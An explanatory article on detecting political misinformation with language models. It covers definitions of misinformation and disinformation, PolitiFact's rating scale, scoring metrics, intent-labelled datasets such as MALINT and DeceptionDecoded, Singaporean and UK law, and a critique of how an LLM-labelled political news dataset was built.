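# Automated detection of political misinformation with language models, and what a factuality label can show

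## What do misinformation, disinformation and "factually incorrect" mean?

Automated misinformation detection uses software to find false or misleading statements in news articles, speeches and social media posts. The software is now often a language model, a program that is trained on large amounts of text and answers written instructions. When given a claim or an article, the model returns a factuality label such as "factually correct" or "factually incorrect", usually with a short reason.

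Automated detection is appealing because of the volume of claims it can process. PolitiFact, a US fact-checking newsroom run by the Poynter Institute, opened in 2007, and its archive up to October 2024 holds roughly 25,000 items. Louis Jacobson, its chief correspondent, told the Greek journalism organisation iMEdD in 2026 that it has about 20 to 25 journalists and editors. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) collected that archive and had fifteen language models each judge more than 6,000 of the claims.

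A factuality label is a narrower thing than the phrase "misinformation detection" suggests, though, and to see why one needs the vocabulary.

### Falsehood and intent

Ruiz Iglesias, Benett and colleagues (2026), in *False memories to fake news*, found the word "misinformation" in academic papers from the 1950s, mostly in medicine and public health. They counted 118 papers with the word in their title, abstract or other metadata in 2011, and 3,380 in 2023. The surge began around 2016, the year of a US presidential election.

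Most people now start from the definitions in a 2017 report that Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan wrote for the Council of Europe. They sorted harmful information by whether it is false and whether the person sharing it means harm. Misinformation is false information shared without intent to harm. Disinformation is false information that the sharer knows is false and shares to do harm. Malinformation is genuine information shared to do harm, often by making private material public.

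Their examples came from that year's French presidential election. After a gunman attacked police on the Champs-Élysées, people shared a rumour they believed, that a second officer had died (misinformation). Hoaxers created a fake version of the Belgian newspaper *Le Soir* with a made-up story about Saudi funding for Emmanuel Macron (disinformation). Just before the final vote, someone leaked emails from Macron's campaign (malinformation).

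Later writers have mostly kept the three words but changed the test from intent to harm to intent to deceive. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a survey of regulation around the world, defines disinformation as false or misleading information that someone creates or spreads to deceive, manipulate or advance an agenda. The change matters in borderline cases, such as a campaigner who lies for a cause she thinks is good and so intends to deceive people but not to harm them.

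The larger disagreement is over whether misinformation must be spread unintentionally or includes any false or misleading information, whatever the sharer's intent. *A survey of expert views on misinformation* polled 150 academics in the winter of 2022–23 and offered them six definitions. The most popular, chosen by 43 per cent, was "false and misleading information". The second most popular, chosen by 30 per cent, added "spread unintentionally". Across all six options, about 60 per cent of the experts chose a definition that didn't mention intent, and 40 per cent chose one that required the spreading to be unintentional. Researchers who use qualitative methods were more likely to choose a definition with this requirement (57 per cent) than quantitative researchers were (30 per cent).

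Yet 75 per cent of the same experts agreed that lies are a form of misinformation, so at least one in seven must have said both that misinformation spreads unintentionally and that it includes lies. These answers are less contradictory than they seem, because intent belongs to whoever is sharing a claim at the time, and the same sentence can change category as it spreads. For example, a party operative may invent a story about an opponent, and a voter who believes it may forward the same text.

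In the broad sense, misinformation is any false or misleading information, and disinformation is the part of it that someone spreads deliberately to deceive. The broad sense is the practical one for automated labelling, because a reader can identify misinformation without knowing whether anyone meant to deceive.

Definitions of "disinformation" differ on whether it includes falsehoods spread for money. *PCoT* (2025), a paper on detecting fake news with language models, quotes the European Union's Code of Practice on Disinformation, which defines it as verifiably false or misleading information that is spread for economic gain or to deceive the public on purpose, and that may cause public harm. Under this definition, a site that makes up election stories for advertising revenue is spreading disinformation. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) ties the word mostly to political or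 social effect, and notes that academics put falsehoods told for financial reward in other categories.

Computer scientists often ignore intent. *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (2025) reports that studies in the field frequently overlook the difference between misinformation and disinformation. Some work does so knowingly. For example, the annotation guidelines in *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection* (2026) define misinformation as unintentional but instruct annotators to count any false or manipulative information as disinformation. *PCoT* also merges the two. A "disinformation" detector may therefore have learned from labels that don't take intent into account.

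### Accuracy and aim

A statement's accuracy and the speaker's aim are separate matters, and combining them gives four cases. The table uses invented examples, where the aim can simply be stated, because a real speaker's aim is hard to establish.

| | Aim: to inform | Aim: to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | A minister reports that unemployment fell from 6 to 5 per cent last year. It did. | The minister reports the same fall at the launch of her jobs scheme, knowing that it happened because people gave up looking for work, and lets the audience credit the scheme. |
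| Inaccurate | The minister misreads a chart and reports a fall to 4 per cent. | The minister knows that the figure is 5 per cent and says 4. |

A factuality label marks a claim as correct or incorrect, but it doesn't show whether the speaker meant to deceive. "Factually incorrect" covers both honest mistakes and lies, and a true statement chosen to mislead is still labeled "factually correct".

Real cases are easy to place by row and much harder to place by column. In 1948 the *Chicago Tribune* printed the headline "Dewey Defeats Truman" before the presidential result was in. The headline was wrong, but nobody supposes that the editors were lying, since the error was bound to embarrass the paper within hours. Intent is harder to judge in a case from August 2026, when Donald Trump said that he had the lowest inflation of the last ten presidents. Cuno-Booth (2026), in *Trump Uses Deceptive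 Chart in False Inflation Boast*, checked the claim for FactCheck.org and found a chart that seems to have been its source. The chart compared price growth over the first 18 months of Trump's second term with the totals for his predecessors' full four-year terms. Cuno-Booth judged the claim false and the comparison misleading, but neither finding settles whether Trump meant to deceive. The chart also shows how a case can end up in the top right cell, since a designer could get every number in such a chart right and still leave readers with a false belief.

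Malinformation does not fit neatly into either column. Leaked emails, for example, can be genuine and deceive nobody but still do the damage the leaker wanted. A system that checks accuracy will correctly label them accurate. Whether accurate but misleading statements should count as misinformation is still disputed. Most of the definitions above include such statements by using the word "misleading", but the term "factually incorrect" does not cover them.

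### Claims, articles and outlets

People attach factuality labels to objects of three different sizes, and a great deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

The smallest unit is the claim, a single statement that evidence can support or contradict. For example, a US congresswoman said that government shutdowns in 2013 and 2018 each cost the economy billions of dollars, and PolitiFact rated her statement True. Even a simple claim needs a date, because its accuracy can change. The *Scoping Review* gives the example "Vaccines for COVID-19 are not available to the public", which was accurate in early 2020 but false by 2021. PolitiFact therefore bases its ratings on the information available when the speaker made the statement.

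An article contains many claims, quotations and opinions, and its writer also chooses what to leave out. Annotators can give it a single verdict, as the analysts for the *MALicious INTent* dataset did, but they need a rule for how its parts determine that verdict.

A label can also cover a whole outlet. NewsGuard, a company whose journalists assess news sites, scores each site's reliability from 0 to 100. DeVerna and colleagues sensibly used those scores to judge the websites that language models cited. Giving every article its publisher's score is riskier, because a newspaper with an excellent record can print a wrong headline and a disreputable site can print an accurate weather forecast.

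### The Truth-O-Meter

For political claims in the United States, the verdicts that researchers lean on most heavily are PolitiFact's. The newsroom rates claims on a six-step scale, the Truth-O-Meter. Adair (2013), in *Principles of PolitiFact*, set out the steps, which come to this in paraphrase:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| True | Accurate, with nothing important left out |
| Mostly True | Accurate, but in need of clarification or further information |
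| Half True | Accurate in part; omits important details or takes something out of context |
| Mostly False | Has some truth in it, but ignores critical facts that would change the impression |
| False | Not accurate |
| Pants on Fire | Not accurate, and ridiculous as well |

The six-point scale measures completeness as well as accuracy. True and Mostly True claims are both accurate, but Mostly True claims leave out some information. Half True and Mostly False also depend on omitted facts and lost context. The middle ratings therefore include claims that are true but misleading, and reducing the six ratings to "correct" and "incorrect" discards that information.

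Reducing the ratings to true and false is also somewhat arbitrary. Until July 2011 the fourth step was called "Barely True". Adair (2011) explained in *A change in the meter* that readers had complained that the old name overemphasised "true". By then the national site had given 267 such ratings, 13 per cent of its total. A program that sorted ratings into true and false by name would have moved all of them from true to false when the name changed, with no change in the facts.

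PolitiFact defines "Pants on Fire" only by whether a claim is ridiculous, so the rating is not a finding that the speaker lied, even though its name comes from a playground rhyme about liars. According to WRAL's *How we determine Truth-O-Meter ratings* (2019), the reporter proposes a rating and three editors vote, with two votes enough to decide. Before the vote, they discuss whether the statement is literally true, whether it has another reading, whether the speaker provided evidence, and how PolitiFact has treated similar statements. These criteria do not include what the speaker knew. Jacobson's 2026 account to iMEdD describes the same scale and panel of three editors still in use.

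### Getting a label from a model, and scoring it

A language model continues text by repeatedly computing which word fragments are likely to come next and adding one of them. To get a factuality label, a researcher writes instructions that the model would naturally continue with a verdict.

DeVerna and colleagues published the instructions they gave the model. They instructed it to act as a fact-checker and judge the accuracy of each claim, but did not ask it about motive. The instructions list the six Truth-O-Meter ratings with PolitiFact's definitions, plus a seventh option, "Not enough information", for when the model cannot decide. The model then receives the speaker's name and the claim, and returns a label and a justification. Each claim is presented in a new conversation, so the model has no memory of earlier claims.

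This set-up is zero-shot, meaning that the prompt contains no worked examples; a five-shot prompt would include five claims with their correct labels. Unless the researcher adds retrieval, a step that fetches documents for the model to read first, the model relies only on what it learned in training. It generates the justification the same way it generates the label, so a fluent justification does not prove that the model used any source.

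Researchers evaluate the labels by comparing them with gold labels, which are human-approved verdicts treated as correct for scoring. In this study, the gold labels are PolitiFact's ratings, though fact-checkers can disagree about them.

Suppose 100 political articles have gold labels and 20 of them are false, a base rate of 20 per cent. A model flags 25 articles as false, of which 15 are false and 10 are true. It misses 5 false articles and correctly passes 70 true ones.

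Precision is the share of flagged articles that are false, here 15 out of 25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of false articles that the model flagged, here 15 out of 20, or 0.75. Raising one often lowers the other. For example, a model that flags every article has perfect recall but low precision. F1 combines the two by dividing twice their product by their sum, which gives 0.67 here.

That figure is only for the label "false". The same calculation for the label "true" gives a precision of 70 out of 75, a recall of 70 out of 80 and an F1 of 0.90. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, about 0.79.

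Macro F1 is useful because accuracy can hide a failure to detect falsehoods. A model that labels every article true gets 80 of the 100 right, five fewer than the working model, but catches no falsehoods. Its F1 is 0.89 for "true" and zero for "false", so its macro F1 is only 0.44.

The procedure is the same for the six Truth-O-Meter ratings, except that the average covers six labels. The main test set of DeVerna and colleagues contained 1,931 False claims and 639 True ones, but macro F1 gives both groups equal weight. They left "Not enough information" out of the average because PolitiFact has no such verdict. Macro F1 ignores the order of the ratings, so calling a Pants on Fire claim False lowers the score about as much as calling it True.

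## Can a system tell from a text whether a falsehood was deliberate?

A system usually can't tell from the text alone whether a falsehood was deliberate, because people who believe a lie can repeat the liar's exact words. Suppose a party operative invents the message "Polling day has moved to Wednesday" to keep his opponents' voters at home. If he posts it once and 99 voters who believe it repeat it word for word, only one of the 100 identical posts is a deliberate falsehood.

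Suppose 100 people send the same false message, and only one of them, an operative, knows it is false. A system that reads only the message gets identical input each time, so it has no grounds for different verdicts. Labeling every copy deliberate catches the operative but wrongly accuses the other 99 people, while labeling every copy an honest mistake is right 99 times out of 100 but misses the only liar. A more capable model would have the same problem, because the message doesn't show whether its sender knew it was false.

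The same problem arises with true statements. Søe's *Algorithmic detection of misinformation and disinformation* (2018) borrows an example from the philosopher Paul Grice. A tutor writes a reference for a student who wants a philosophy job, and praises only his English and his attendance. Readers infer that he is no good at philosophy. The letter is fair if he is bad at it, but the same true sentences are deceptive if he is good at it and the tutor wants to stop him from getting the job.

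Søe concluded that a detector would have to recognise what is misleading and what is intended, and that checking truth would do neither. She also doubted that algorithms could work out what a speaker implies. She wrote before modern language models, which can often infer from a tutor's reference letter that the student is weak at philosophy, even when the letter only implies it. But classifying the letter would still require information about how good he is at philosophy and what the tutor believed.

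### What must be true of the speaker

Fallis (2015), in *What Is Disinformation?*, tests earlier definitions of disinformation against counterexamples. Saying something you know to be false is not enough to count, because that would include jokes, sarcasm and road maps, whose makers know the roads aren't drawn to scale. Disinformation needn't be false either. When pursuers who did not recognise Saint Athanasius asked him where the traitor Athanasius was, he told them "Not far away", which was true but misled them.

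Fallis defines disinformation as misleading information that has the function of misleading. A function can come from design, as with a chair, or from evolution, as with a heart. Similarly, a message can have the function of misleading because its source intends it to mislead, or because its source systematically benefits when it does.

Fallis's benefit route is meant to cover conspiracy theories. Many people who spread them believe them, so it may be that nobody involved is lying, but websites attract more readers by promoting them. Fallis therefore thinks it is no accident that the claims mislead. Rambod, Samadi and Eslami (2026) build on the same case to argue that individual intention can't be the only test. This notion of disinformation is wider than the usual one, which requires a deliberate deceiver, and it would count some sincere believers as spreading disinformation.

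People who accept the usual definition still disagree about whose intention counts. A press secretary may innocently pass on her boss's lie. Fallis still counts this as disinformation, because the boss means to mislead. eCampusOntario's textbook chapter *Disinformation* quotes the opposite view, that disinformation "turns into misinformation" once people share it without realising that it is false. On either view, one has to trace the message to the person whose intention counts.

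Fallis compares being disinformation to being a genuine Van Gogh. A molecule-for-molecule copy of *The Starry Night* would not be a Van Gogh, because Van Gogh didn't paint it. The difference is in the painting's history, so inspecting the canvas would not reveal it.

An expert can often guess who painted a picture by looking at it, and a text can likewise hold some evidence of whether a falsehood was deliberate. Fallis hopes that research on lie detection will help to identify disinformation, and he cites a finding that liars are somewhat less likely to use first-person pronouns. A forged document or an invented quotation is a stronger clue, since somebody must have made it up. But such clues concern the person who composed the text, and they remain in any copy shared by someone who believes it.

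### MALINT: asking annotators what an article is for

In *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection*, Arkadiusz Modzelewski and colleagues tried to label intent directly in MALINT, a corpus of 1,600 English news articles. They collected the articles from about 50 mainstream and fringe online sources and hid experts' ratings of those sources from the annotators. An annotator and a supervisor independently labelled each article as credible, disinformation or "hard to say", then discussed any disagreement, with a senior fact-checker available for difficult cases. The final corpus contains 584 disinformation articles (36.5 per cent).

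That label does not establish intent, since it also covers honest errors. The team included these because an author's intention "can only be presumed" in most cases. The annotators then made that presumption and assigned purposes to the disinformation articles, choosing several, one or none from a list of five: undermining public institutions, changing political views, undermining international organisations and alliances, promoting social antagonism, and promoting anti-scientific views.

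The team describes malicious intent as a generalisation of a narrative that recurs across disinformation articles. In effect, the label records what kind of story an article tells and whose cause such stories tend to serve. If a sincere anti-vaccine blogger and a paid propagandist wrote the same article, both would get the label "promoting anti-scientific views".

Before any discussion, the annotator and the supervisor agreed on 85 per cent of the credibility labels and 65 per cent of the purposes. Two people assigning credibility labels at random, in the corpus's final proportions, would agree about 54 per cent of the time, so 85 per cent is good but less impressive than it looks. Agreement passed 95 per cent after a further review and more discussion. This shows that trained people can come to agree on how to read a text, but not that they have identified what the writer intended.

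The researchers then tested how well 12 models could reproduce the annotators' choices. Seven were small models from the BERT family, which the team trained further on 770 of the labelled articles. The other five were larger language models that got instructions but no examples: GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. The table gives F1 scores for each purpose. The word-count baseline is a simple statistical model that uses how often each word appears in an article, but not the order of the words.

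| Purpose | Best model | Its F1 | Word-count baseline | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-scientific views | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.738 | 0.595 | 0.122 |
| Undermining institutions | GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.702 | 0.581 | 0.279 |
| Undermining alliances | DeBERTa V3 Large | 0.649 | 0.477 | 0.205 |
| Social antagonism | BERT Base | 0.614 | 0.424 | 0.179 |
| Changing political views | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.496 | 0.376 | 0.162 |

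In the baseline column, counting words reaches about 70 to 83 per cent of the best score, which suggests that a good part of "intent" here is subject matter. For example, an article that keeps mentioning NATO is fairly likely to be labelled "undermining alliances". Models had the most trouble identifying the purpose that matters most for political misinformation, changing political views.

When a model had to assign all five purposes at once, the best small model scored 0.82 on a version of F1 that gives common labels more weight, and the best large one scored 0.57. The small models had an advantage because they learned the annotators' habits from examples. All five large models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may well match the annotators better, but they would still be matching the annotators' presumptions about purpose.

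### Does reasoning about intent help?

Modzelewski's team also tested whether a model detects disinformation better if it analyzes the text for intent first. The idea comes from inoculation theory in psychology, which holds that people resist persuasion better after being warned about it and practicing how to answer it. The researchers first give the model the text and a description of the five purposes, and it answers yes or no to each with a reason. They then give it the text again, along with its own analysis and a warning that the text may hide malicious intent, and it classifies the text as disinformation or not.

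Average F1 rose from 0.716 to 0.778 across five English datasets and five models. News articles gained more (0.731 to 0.805) than social media posts (0.686 to 0.720). The average gain in six other languages was about 20 per cent. But on a set of posts about Covid-19, Llama 3.3 did worse with the extra step under all three prompts the team tried.

This is a useful improvement in detecting disinformation as these datasets define it. It is weak evidence that the models were reading minds. A model could improve its score on MALINT without separating lies from honest errors. Nor did the gain clearly depend on getting the intent right. The team split the articles by whether the model had guessed each purpose correctly, and in 10 of the 25 combinations of model and purpose the F1 for disinformation was higher where the guess was wrong. (The comparison is rough, because the two groups of articles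 probably contain different shares of disinformation.)

The team compared ordinary prompts with prompts that contained both the warning and the analysis, so part of the gain may have come from the warning alone, which could have made the models more likely to make accusations. An experiment on a different dataset suggests that this is a serious possibility.

### DeceptionDecoded: writing the intent in

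Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Through Deception*, avoid presuming intent by making the misleading news themselves. They started from 2,000 captioned news photographs with accompanying articles from trustworthy outlets. For each, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o act as a news creator. It chose up to three areas to influence, such as political polarisation or public health, and wrote a plan for doing so. Then it rewrote the caption to fit the plan, or described a new picture for an image generator to draw. Each original produced three variants of the caption and three of the image (a subtle distortion, a blunt one and a faithful version), so the dataset, DeceptionDecoded, has 12,000 items.

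One photograph shows residents laying flowers near the village of Grabovo in Ukraine, where Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 crashed. In the subtle variant, the locals gather near the wreckage, "seemingly indifferent", while in the blunt one they celebrate.

Three graduate students judged whether each change in 240 of the items could plausibly mislead an average reader. Their majority verdict matched the dataset's label for 99 per cent of the captions and 89 per cent of the images. This check concerned the effect on readers, and the students had no real author whose motives they could examine.

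Wu and colleagues tested 14 models that accept both images and text. Given the original article for comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 93 per cent of the blunt caption changes and 72 per cent of the subtle ones, and correctly accepted 92 per cent of the faithful rewrites. It did worse on images, catching 74 per cent of the blunt changes and 53 per cent of the subtle ones. Two of the smaller models judged everything honest.

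GPT-4o caught 70 per cent of the subtle caption changes when it had the picture, the caption and the original article, but 22 per cent without the article. For the blunt changes, the figure fell from 93 to 52 per cent. The model therefore mostly detected mismatches with a trusted account of the same event. This kind of fact-checking is useful, but an honest mistake would produce the same mismatch as a deliberate falsehood.

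Wu and colleagues also added hints to the prompt. GPT-4o identified 71 per cent of misleading items without a hint and 88 per cent with a hint that the item might contain intentional distortions. The same hint lowered its accuracy on honest items from 82 to 61 per cent. A hint that the content was reliable lowered its success on misleading items to 29 per cent. The MALINT experiment used the same kind of warning, and a model that labels items as deceptive more readily will find more disinformation but also mislabel more honest writing.

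This design lets researchers test whether a model recognises what a hostile editor intended, because the intent was part of the instructions and is therefore known for certain. The best F1 for naming the intended area of influence was about 75 per cent for captions and 55 per cent for images. Training on 6,000 of the items also raised the macro F1 of the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on FakeNewsNet, an existing misinformation benchmark, from 45 to 69 per cent.

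The design can't show whether a model can tell a lie from a mistake, because the dataset contains no mistakes. Every misleading item comes from a simulated deceiver and every faithful one from a simulated honest reporter. A model with no concept of intent could therefore score perfectly on "misleading intent detection" just by recognising misleading captions. A fair test would need pairs of identical captions, one written by a propagandist and the other by a picture editor who misread the photograph and wrote "seemingly indifferent" in good faith. A model that saw only the news item could do no better than chance on those pairs.

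It is also unclear how closely GPT-4o's imagined propagandists resemble real ones. To limit harm, the team excluded source captions that named specific people or national leaders, which leaves a gap because many political falsehoods are about named politicians.

### Evidence that does bear on intent

The best evidence that a falsehood was deliberate is a record of what the speaker knew at the time. After the 2020 US presidential election, Fox News broadcast claims that machines made by Dominion Voting Systems had helped to rig the vote. Dominion sued for defamation, and its lawyers obtained private messages in which Fox hosts and executives dismissed the claims. Fox settled in April 2023 for $787.5 million. Going by the broadcast transcripts alone, the network could have believed its guests, but the messages made that hard to defend.

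Repetition after a correction is weaker evidence of intent but easier to observe. Fallis argues that if a source sees that people have the wrong idea and could correct them but doesn't, their error is no longer an accident. Even a satirical story would become disinformation, he thinks, if its editors seriously defended it as accurate. But a speaker may never have seen the correction, or may have read it and thought the fact-checker wrong, so even twenty repetitions of a false claim don't establish that the falsehood was deliberate.

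Payment is evidence of a motive to mislead. Fallis counts a message as disinformation if its source systematically benefits from misleading people. The ordinary definition requires intent to mislead, which payment makes more likely but doesn't prove, since a paid spokesman may believe every word.

Social media companies seldom see evidence that users privately doubt what they post, but they can see where users log in from, who pays for advertisements and which accounts act together. Meta prohibits what it calls coordinated inauthentic behaviour, meaning coordinated efforts to manipulate public debate in which fake accounts are central. It says it enforces this policy based on behaviour, regardless of who is behind the accounts or what they post.

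Meta's threat report for the first quarter of 2025 describes the removal of 658 Facebook accounts, 14 Facebook pages and two Instagram accounts that the company traced to Romania. Many of the accounts posed as locals interested in sport, travel or local news, and they commented on posts by politicians and news outlets. The operators hid their location behind proxy servers and ran matching personas on other platforms. Meta did not need to judge whether any of the comments were false to remove the accounts.

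Login and payment records can show that somebody was deceiving people about who was speaking. They don't show that what was said was untrue, since a fake persona can post accurate unemployment figures, or that every participant was lying, since a hired commenter may agree with the script. A language model could help investigators sort through these records, but it would then be using more than the text.

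### Two laws, two tests

The importance of whether a falsehood was deliberate depends on how the verdict will be used, and the laws of Singapore and the United Kingdom treat intent very differently.

Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA) allows officials to issue orders without examining what the speaker knew. According to the POFMA Office's *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act* page, an order requires that someone has communicated a false statement of fact in Singapore through the internet and that the order is in the public interest. The main tool is a correction direction, which does not require removal of the falsehood. In more serious cases, officials can order people to stop communicating the statement or order that access to it be disabled.

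Under section 2 of Singapore's *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2019), a statement is false if it is false or misleading, wholly or in part, on its own or in context. This definition covers some accurate statements that a narrow factuality label would not mark as false.

POFMA's criminal offence does depend on state of mind. Section 7, reproduced in LawPlayer's *Communication of false statements of fact in Singapore*, applies to a person who knows or has reason to believe that a statement is false and that spreading it is likely to have one of several listed effects, such as damaging public health or influencing an election. The Parliament of Singapore's *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Bill* (2019) also had clauses on making bots to spread false statements and on providing services for spreading them. These clauses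 are closer to the behaviour that platforms police.

Section 179 of the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 makes it an offence to send information that the sender knows to be false, if the sender intends it to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm" to people likely to encounter it and has no reasonable excuse. The penalty is a fine, a prison term of less than a year, or both. According to Antoniou, of the University of Essex, the offence came into force on 31 January 2024.

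| | POFMA direction | POFMA section 7 offence | UK section 179 offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | False or misleading statement of fact | False or misleading statement of fact | False information |
| Speaker's knowledge | Not a condition | Knows, or has reason to believe, that it is false | Knows that it is false |
| Harm | Order must be in the public interest | Speaker knows, or has reason to believe, that a listed effect is likely | Sender intends non-trivial psychological or physical harm |

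In Singapore, the operative who invented the false message about polling day and a voter who repeated it could both receive a correction direction. In the UK, the voter commits no offence under section 179, because she believes the message. The operative knows it is false, but he may not be guilty under section 179 either. The offence in effect requires intent to cause psychological or physical harm, and much political lying has other aims. He wanted to keep people from voting, and it isn't obvious that this counts as such harm. He might still be liable under election law.

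A dependable "factually incorrect" label would help meet the first condition for a Singaporean direction. It would help a British prosecutor much less, because the prosecutor would still have to prove what the sender knew and what harm the sender intended. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) expects knowledge of falsity to be hard to prove in social media cases, where context can greatly change a message's meaning, and notes that the official guidelines offer no real help with this.

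## How does a language model label thousands of political articles?

In *Fact or Fiction?*, presented at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, Chatrath, Lotif and Raza (2024) had five small language models sort 6,100 political news articles into "factually correct" and "factually incorrect". Models drafted the labels, people reviewed the drafts, and the researchers scored the same models against the reviewed versions, which they treated as gold labels. The best model matched the gold labels 89.3 per cent of the time. The models are outdated by the standards of late 2026, but other teams have since built datasets in much the same way, so this section goes through the method step by step and examines what the 89.3 per cent measures.

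### Collecting the articles

Chatrath and colleagues gathered news about North American politics from 6 May 2023 to 6 May 2024. Their software copied articles it found through Google's RSS feeds, which are machine-readable lists of new stories. From these they took a sample covering 16 sources and 26 listed topics, such as immigration, abortion and tax reform, with international relations listed twice.

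The 16 sources are mostly large and respectable. They include Reuters, the Associated Press, the BBC, CNN, Fox News, *The New York Times* and the Canadian broadcaster CBC, along with the Pew Research Center, which publishes polls. None is known for inventing stories. Such outlets make mistakes and publish plenty of slanted material, but probably only a small minority of their articles are false.

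### The instructions

Each article went to five models that anyone can download and run: Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B from Meta, Mistral-7B from Mistral, Gemma-2-9B from Google and Phi-3-medium from Microsoft. The "8B" means eight billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. These were small models even in 2024.

The researchers told each model that it was a news fact-checking bot and gave it definitions of misinformation and disinformation based on the sharer's intent. They told it to verify the key claims against several reliable sources, look for logical fallacies, consider the source's history and possible motives, and check for hate speech or an intent to spread prejudice. The model could answer only "Factually Correct" or "Factually Incorrect" and could add a short explanation.

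The models had no way to verify anything against several reliable sources, because the pipeline Chatrath and colleagues describe has no retrieval step.

Limiting the model to two answers causes a separate problem. If a campaign writes an accurate article to stir up prejudice, the instructions count that motive against the article, but the model can only register this by labeling the article factually incorrect, which it isn't. The same label could therefore result from either slant or a wrong figure.

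### Two seconds a label

The team ran every model twice, once zero-shot and once five-shot. The table gives the share of gold labels that each run matched and the time it took.

| Model | Zero-shot accuracy | Five-shot accuracy | Zero-shot time | Five-shot time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 80.4% | 89.3% | 3 h 23 min | 5 h 5 min |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.5% | 82.1% | 3 h 58 min | 4 h 15 min |
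| Mistral-7B | 80.0% | 82.5% | 3 h 10 min | 4 h 5 min |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.6% | 83.3% | 3 h 5 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Phi-3-medium | 80.7% | 86.9% | 2 h 40 min | 3 h 52 min |

Chatrath and colleagues put the computing time at 16.67 hours for five models to label 6,000 articles each on one graphics processor, or two seconds a label. That total roughly matches the sum of the zero-shot runs. The five-shot runs add up to about 22.5 hours because the models must process the five examples again with every article. A person labeling the same 6,000 articles in 16.67 hours would have ten seconds for each.

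Every model did better with examples, with gains ranging from 2.5 points (Mistral) to 8.9 (Llama-3). Examples may make a model better at spotting falsehoods, but they also show it how the researchers apply the labels. When the instructions mix accuracy with motive and prejudice, that information could easily be worth several points.

### Who wrote the answer key?

The researchers first made the gold labels by taking a majority vote of the models, so each model was later scored against labels that its own vote had helped to set. Three reviewers then assessed the results, resolved the discrepancies they could and passed the rest to a senior reviewer. An appendix describes the review team as twelve volunteers, at least seven of them students, so perhaps three of them looked at each article.

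A model's score can rise a lot when its own vote helps decide the correct answers. Suppose we toss five coins for each article and count the majority result as correct. A given coin matches the majority whenever at least two of the other four land the same way, which happens 11 times out of 16, so each coin scores about 69 per cent. The language models scored between 74.5 and 89.3 per cent. They certainly weren't guessing at random, but some part of those scores comes from the same effect.

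Human review would shrink that part by an amount that depends on how many draft labels the reviewers overturned. Chatrath and colleagues don't report that number, how often the reviewers agreed before discussion, or whether the zero-shot or the five-shot answers were used in the vote. If the five-shot answers were used, the five-shot runs had an advantage that has nothing to do with fact-checking.

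A vote among models cancels out mistakes that only one of them makes, but not mistakes they share. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), an audit of three models on six annotation tasks, found that all three softened strong political judgements towards neutral labels when they classified a text's stance.

### How many articles were "incorrect"?

Chatrath and colleagues don't report what share of the articles were labelled factually incorrect, which makes accuracy figures hard to interpret. If the share were 10 per cent, answering "factually correct" every time would be 90 per cent accurate, higher than any of the ten runs.

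The paper reports precision and recall, but recall equals accuracy to the last decimal in every row. This happens when researchers average the recall of the two labels, weighted by how common each label is, because that average equals the share of all articles that the model labeled correctly. Readers therefore can't tell from the paper how many incorrect articles a model caught.

The published scores allow a rough estimate of the missing share. With two labels, each row of scores depends on how common the rarer label is and how often the model makes each of the two possible mistakes. Accuracy, average precision and average F1 give three equations for these three unknowns. For Llama-3.1 zero-shot, the published values are 74.5, 81.0 and 74.7. If the rarer label covered 30 per cent of the articles, the first two values would imply an F1 of about 75.6, and if it covered 50 per cent, about 73.1.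 The published F1 of 74.7 implies a share of about 39 per cent. The other nine rows also fit a share of just under 40 per cent.

Always giving the more common label would score about 61 per cent, and every run scored well above that.

Either about 39 per cent or about 61 per cent of the scored articles were labelled factually incorrect. The equations can't show which, because they give the same result if the two labels are swapped. Both figures are surprisingly high for articles from outlets such as Reuters, the BBC and the Associated Press. The researchers may have balanced the sample on purpose, though they don't mention doing so. More likely, "factually incorrect" covered much more than factual error. The reviewers followed guidelines for identifying disinformation, and Chatrath and colleagues describe the dataset in their abstract as "labelled for bias". An accurate article with a heavy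 slant could be labelled factually incorrect under either standard.

A later dataset from an overlapping team supports the same conclusion. For *VLDBench*, Raza, Vayani and colleagues (2025) collected 31,339 illustrated articles from 58 news sources, including CNN, the *Financial Times* and *The New York Times*. GPT-4o marked each article as likely or unlikely to contain disinformation, and 22 reviewers went over its labels and reasons. The dataset labels 57.1 per cent of the articles "likely". But the paper defines disinformation as false, misleading or manipulated information that someone created or spread intentionally to deceive, harm or influence, and it seems unlikely that most of what these newsrooms publish meets that definition. GPT-4o was probably responding to opinion, loaded wording and one-sided framing, which would be much less surprising to find in these articles.

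Raza and colleagues also had experts label 1,000 of the articles without seeing GPT-4o's answers. GPT-4o's labels scored an F1 of 0.89, and the experts' own labels scored 0.92. This suggests that a model with a prompt and people with guidelines can label articles similarly, but their agreement doesn't show whether the labels separate false articles from true ones.

### Reviewing a label that is already there

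Human review is meant to make up for the weaknesses of this design. *Fake News Detection* (Raza, Paulen-Patterson and Ding, 2024) describes a larger review than the one in *Fact or Fiction?*. A stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, labelled 10,000 political articles as real or fake, with two examples in its prompt. Eight reviewers, four experts and four students, then each went through all 10,000 over four weeks. Their agreement was about 72 per cent, and they settled the disputed articles in meetings.

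A reviewer who did nothing else for eight hours every weekday would have had 58 seconds per article. That is enough time to read a short article and see whether the label looks obviously wrong, but not to call a ministry or find the original statistics. The reviewers must therefore mostly have been judging whether GPT-4's label was plausible.

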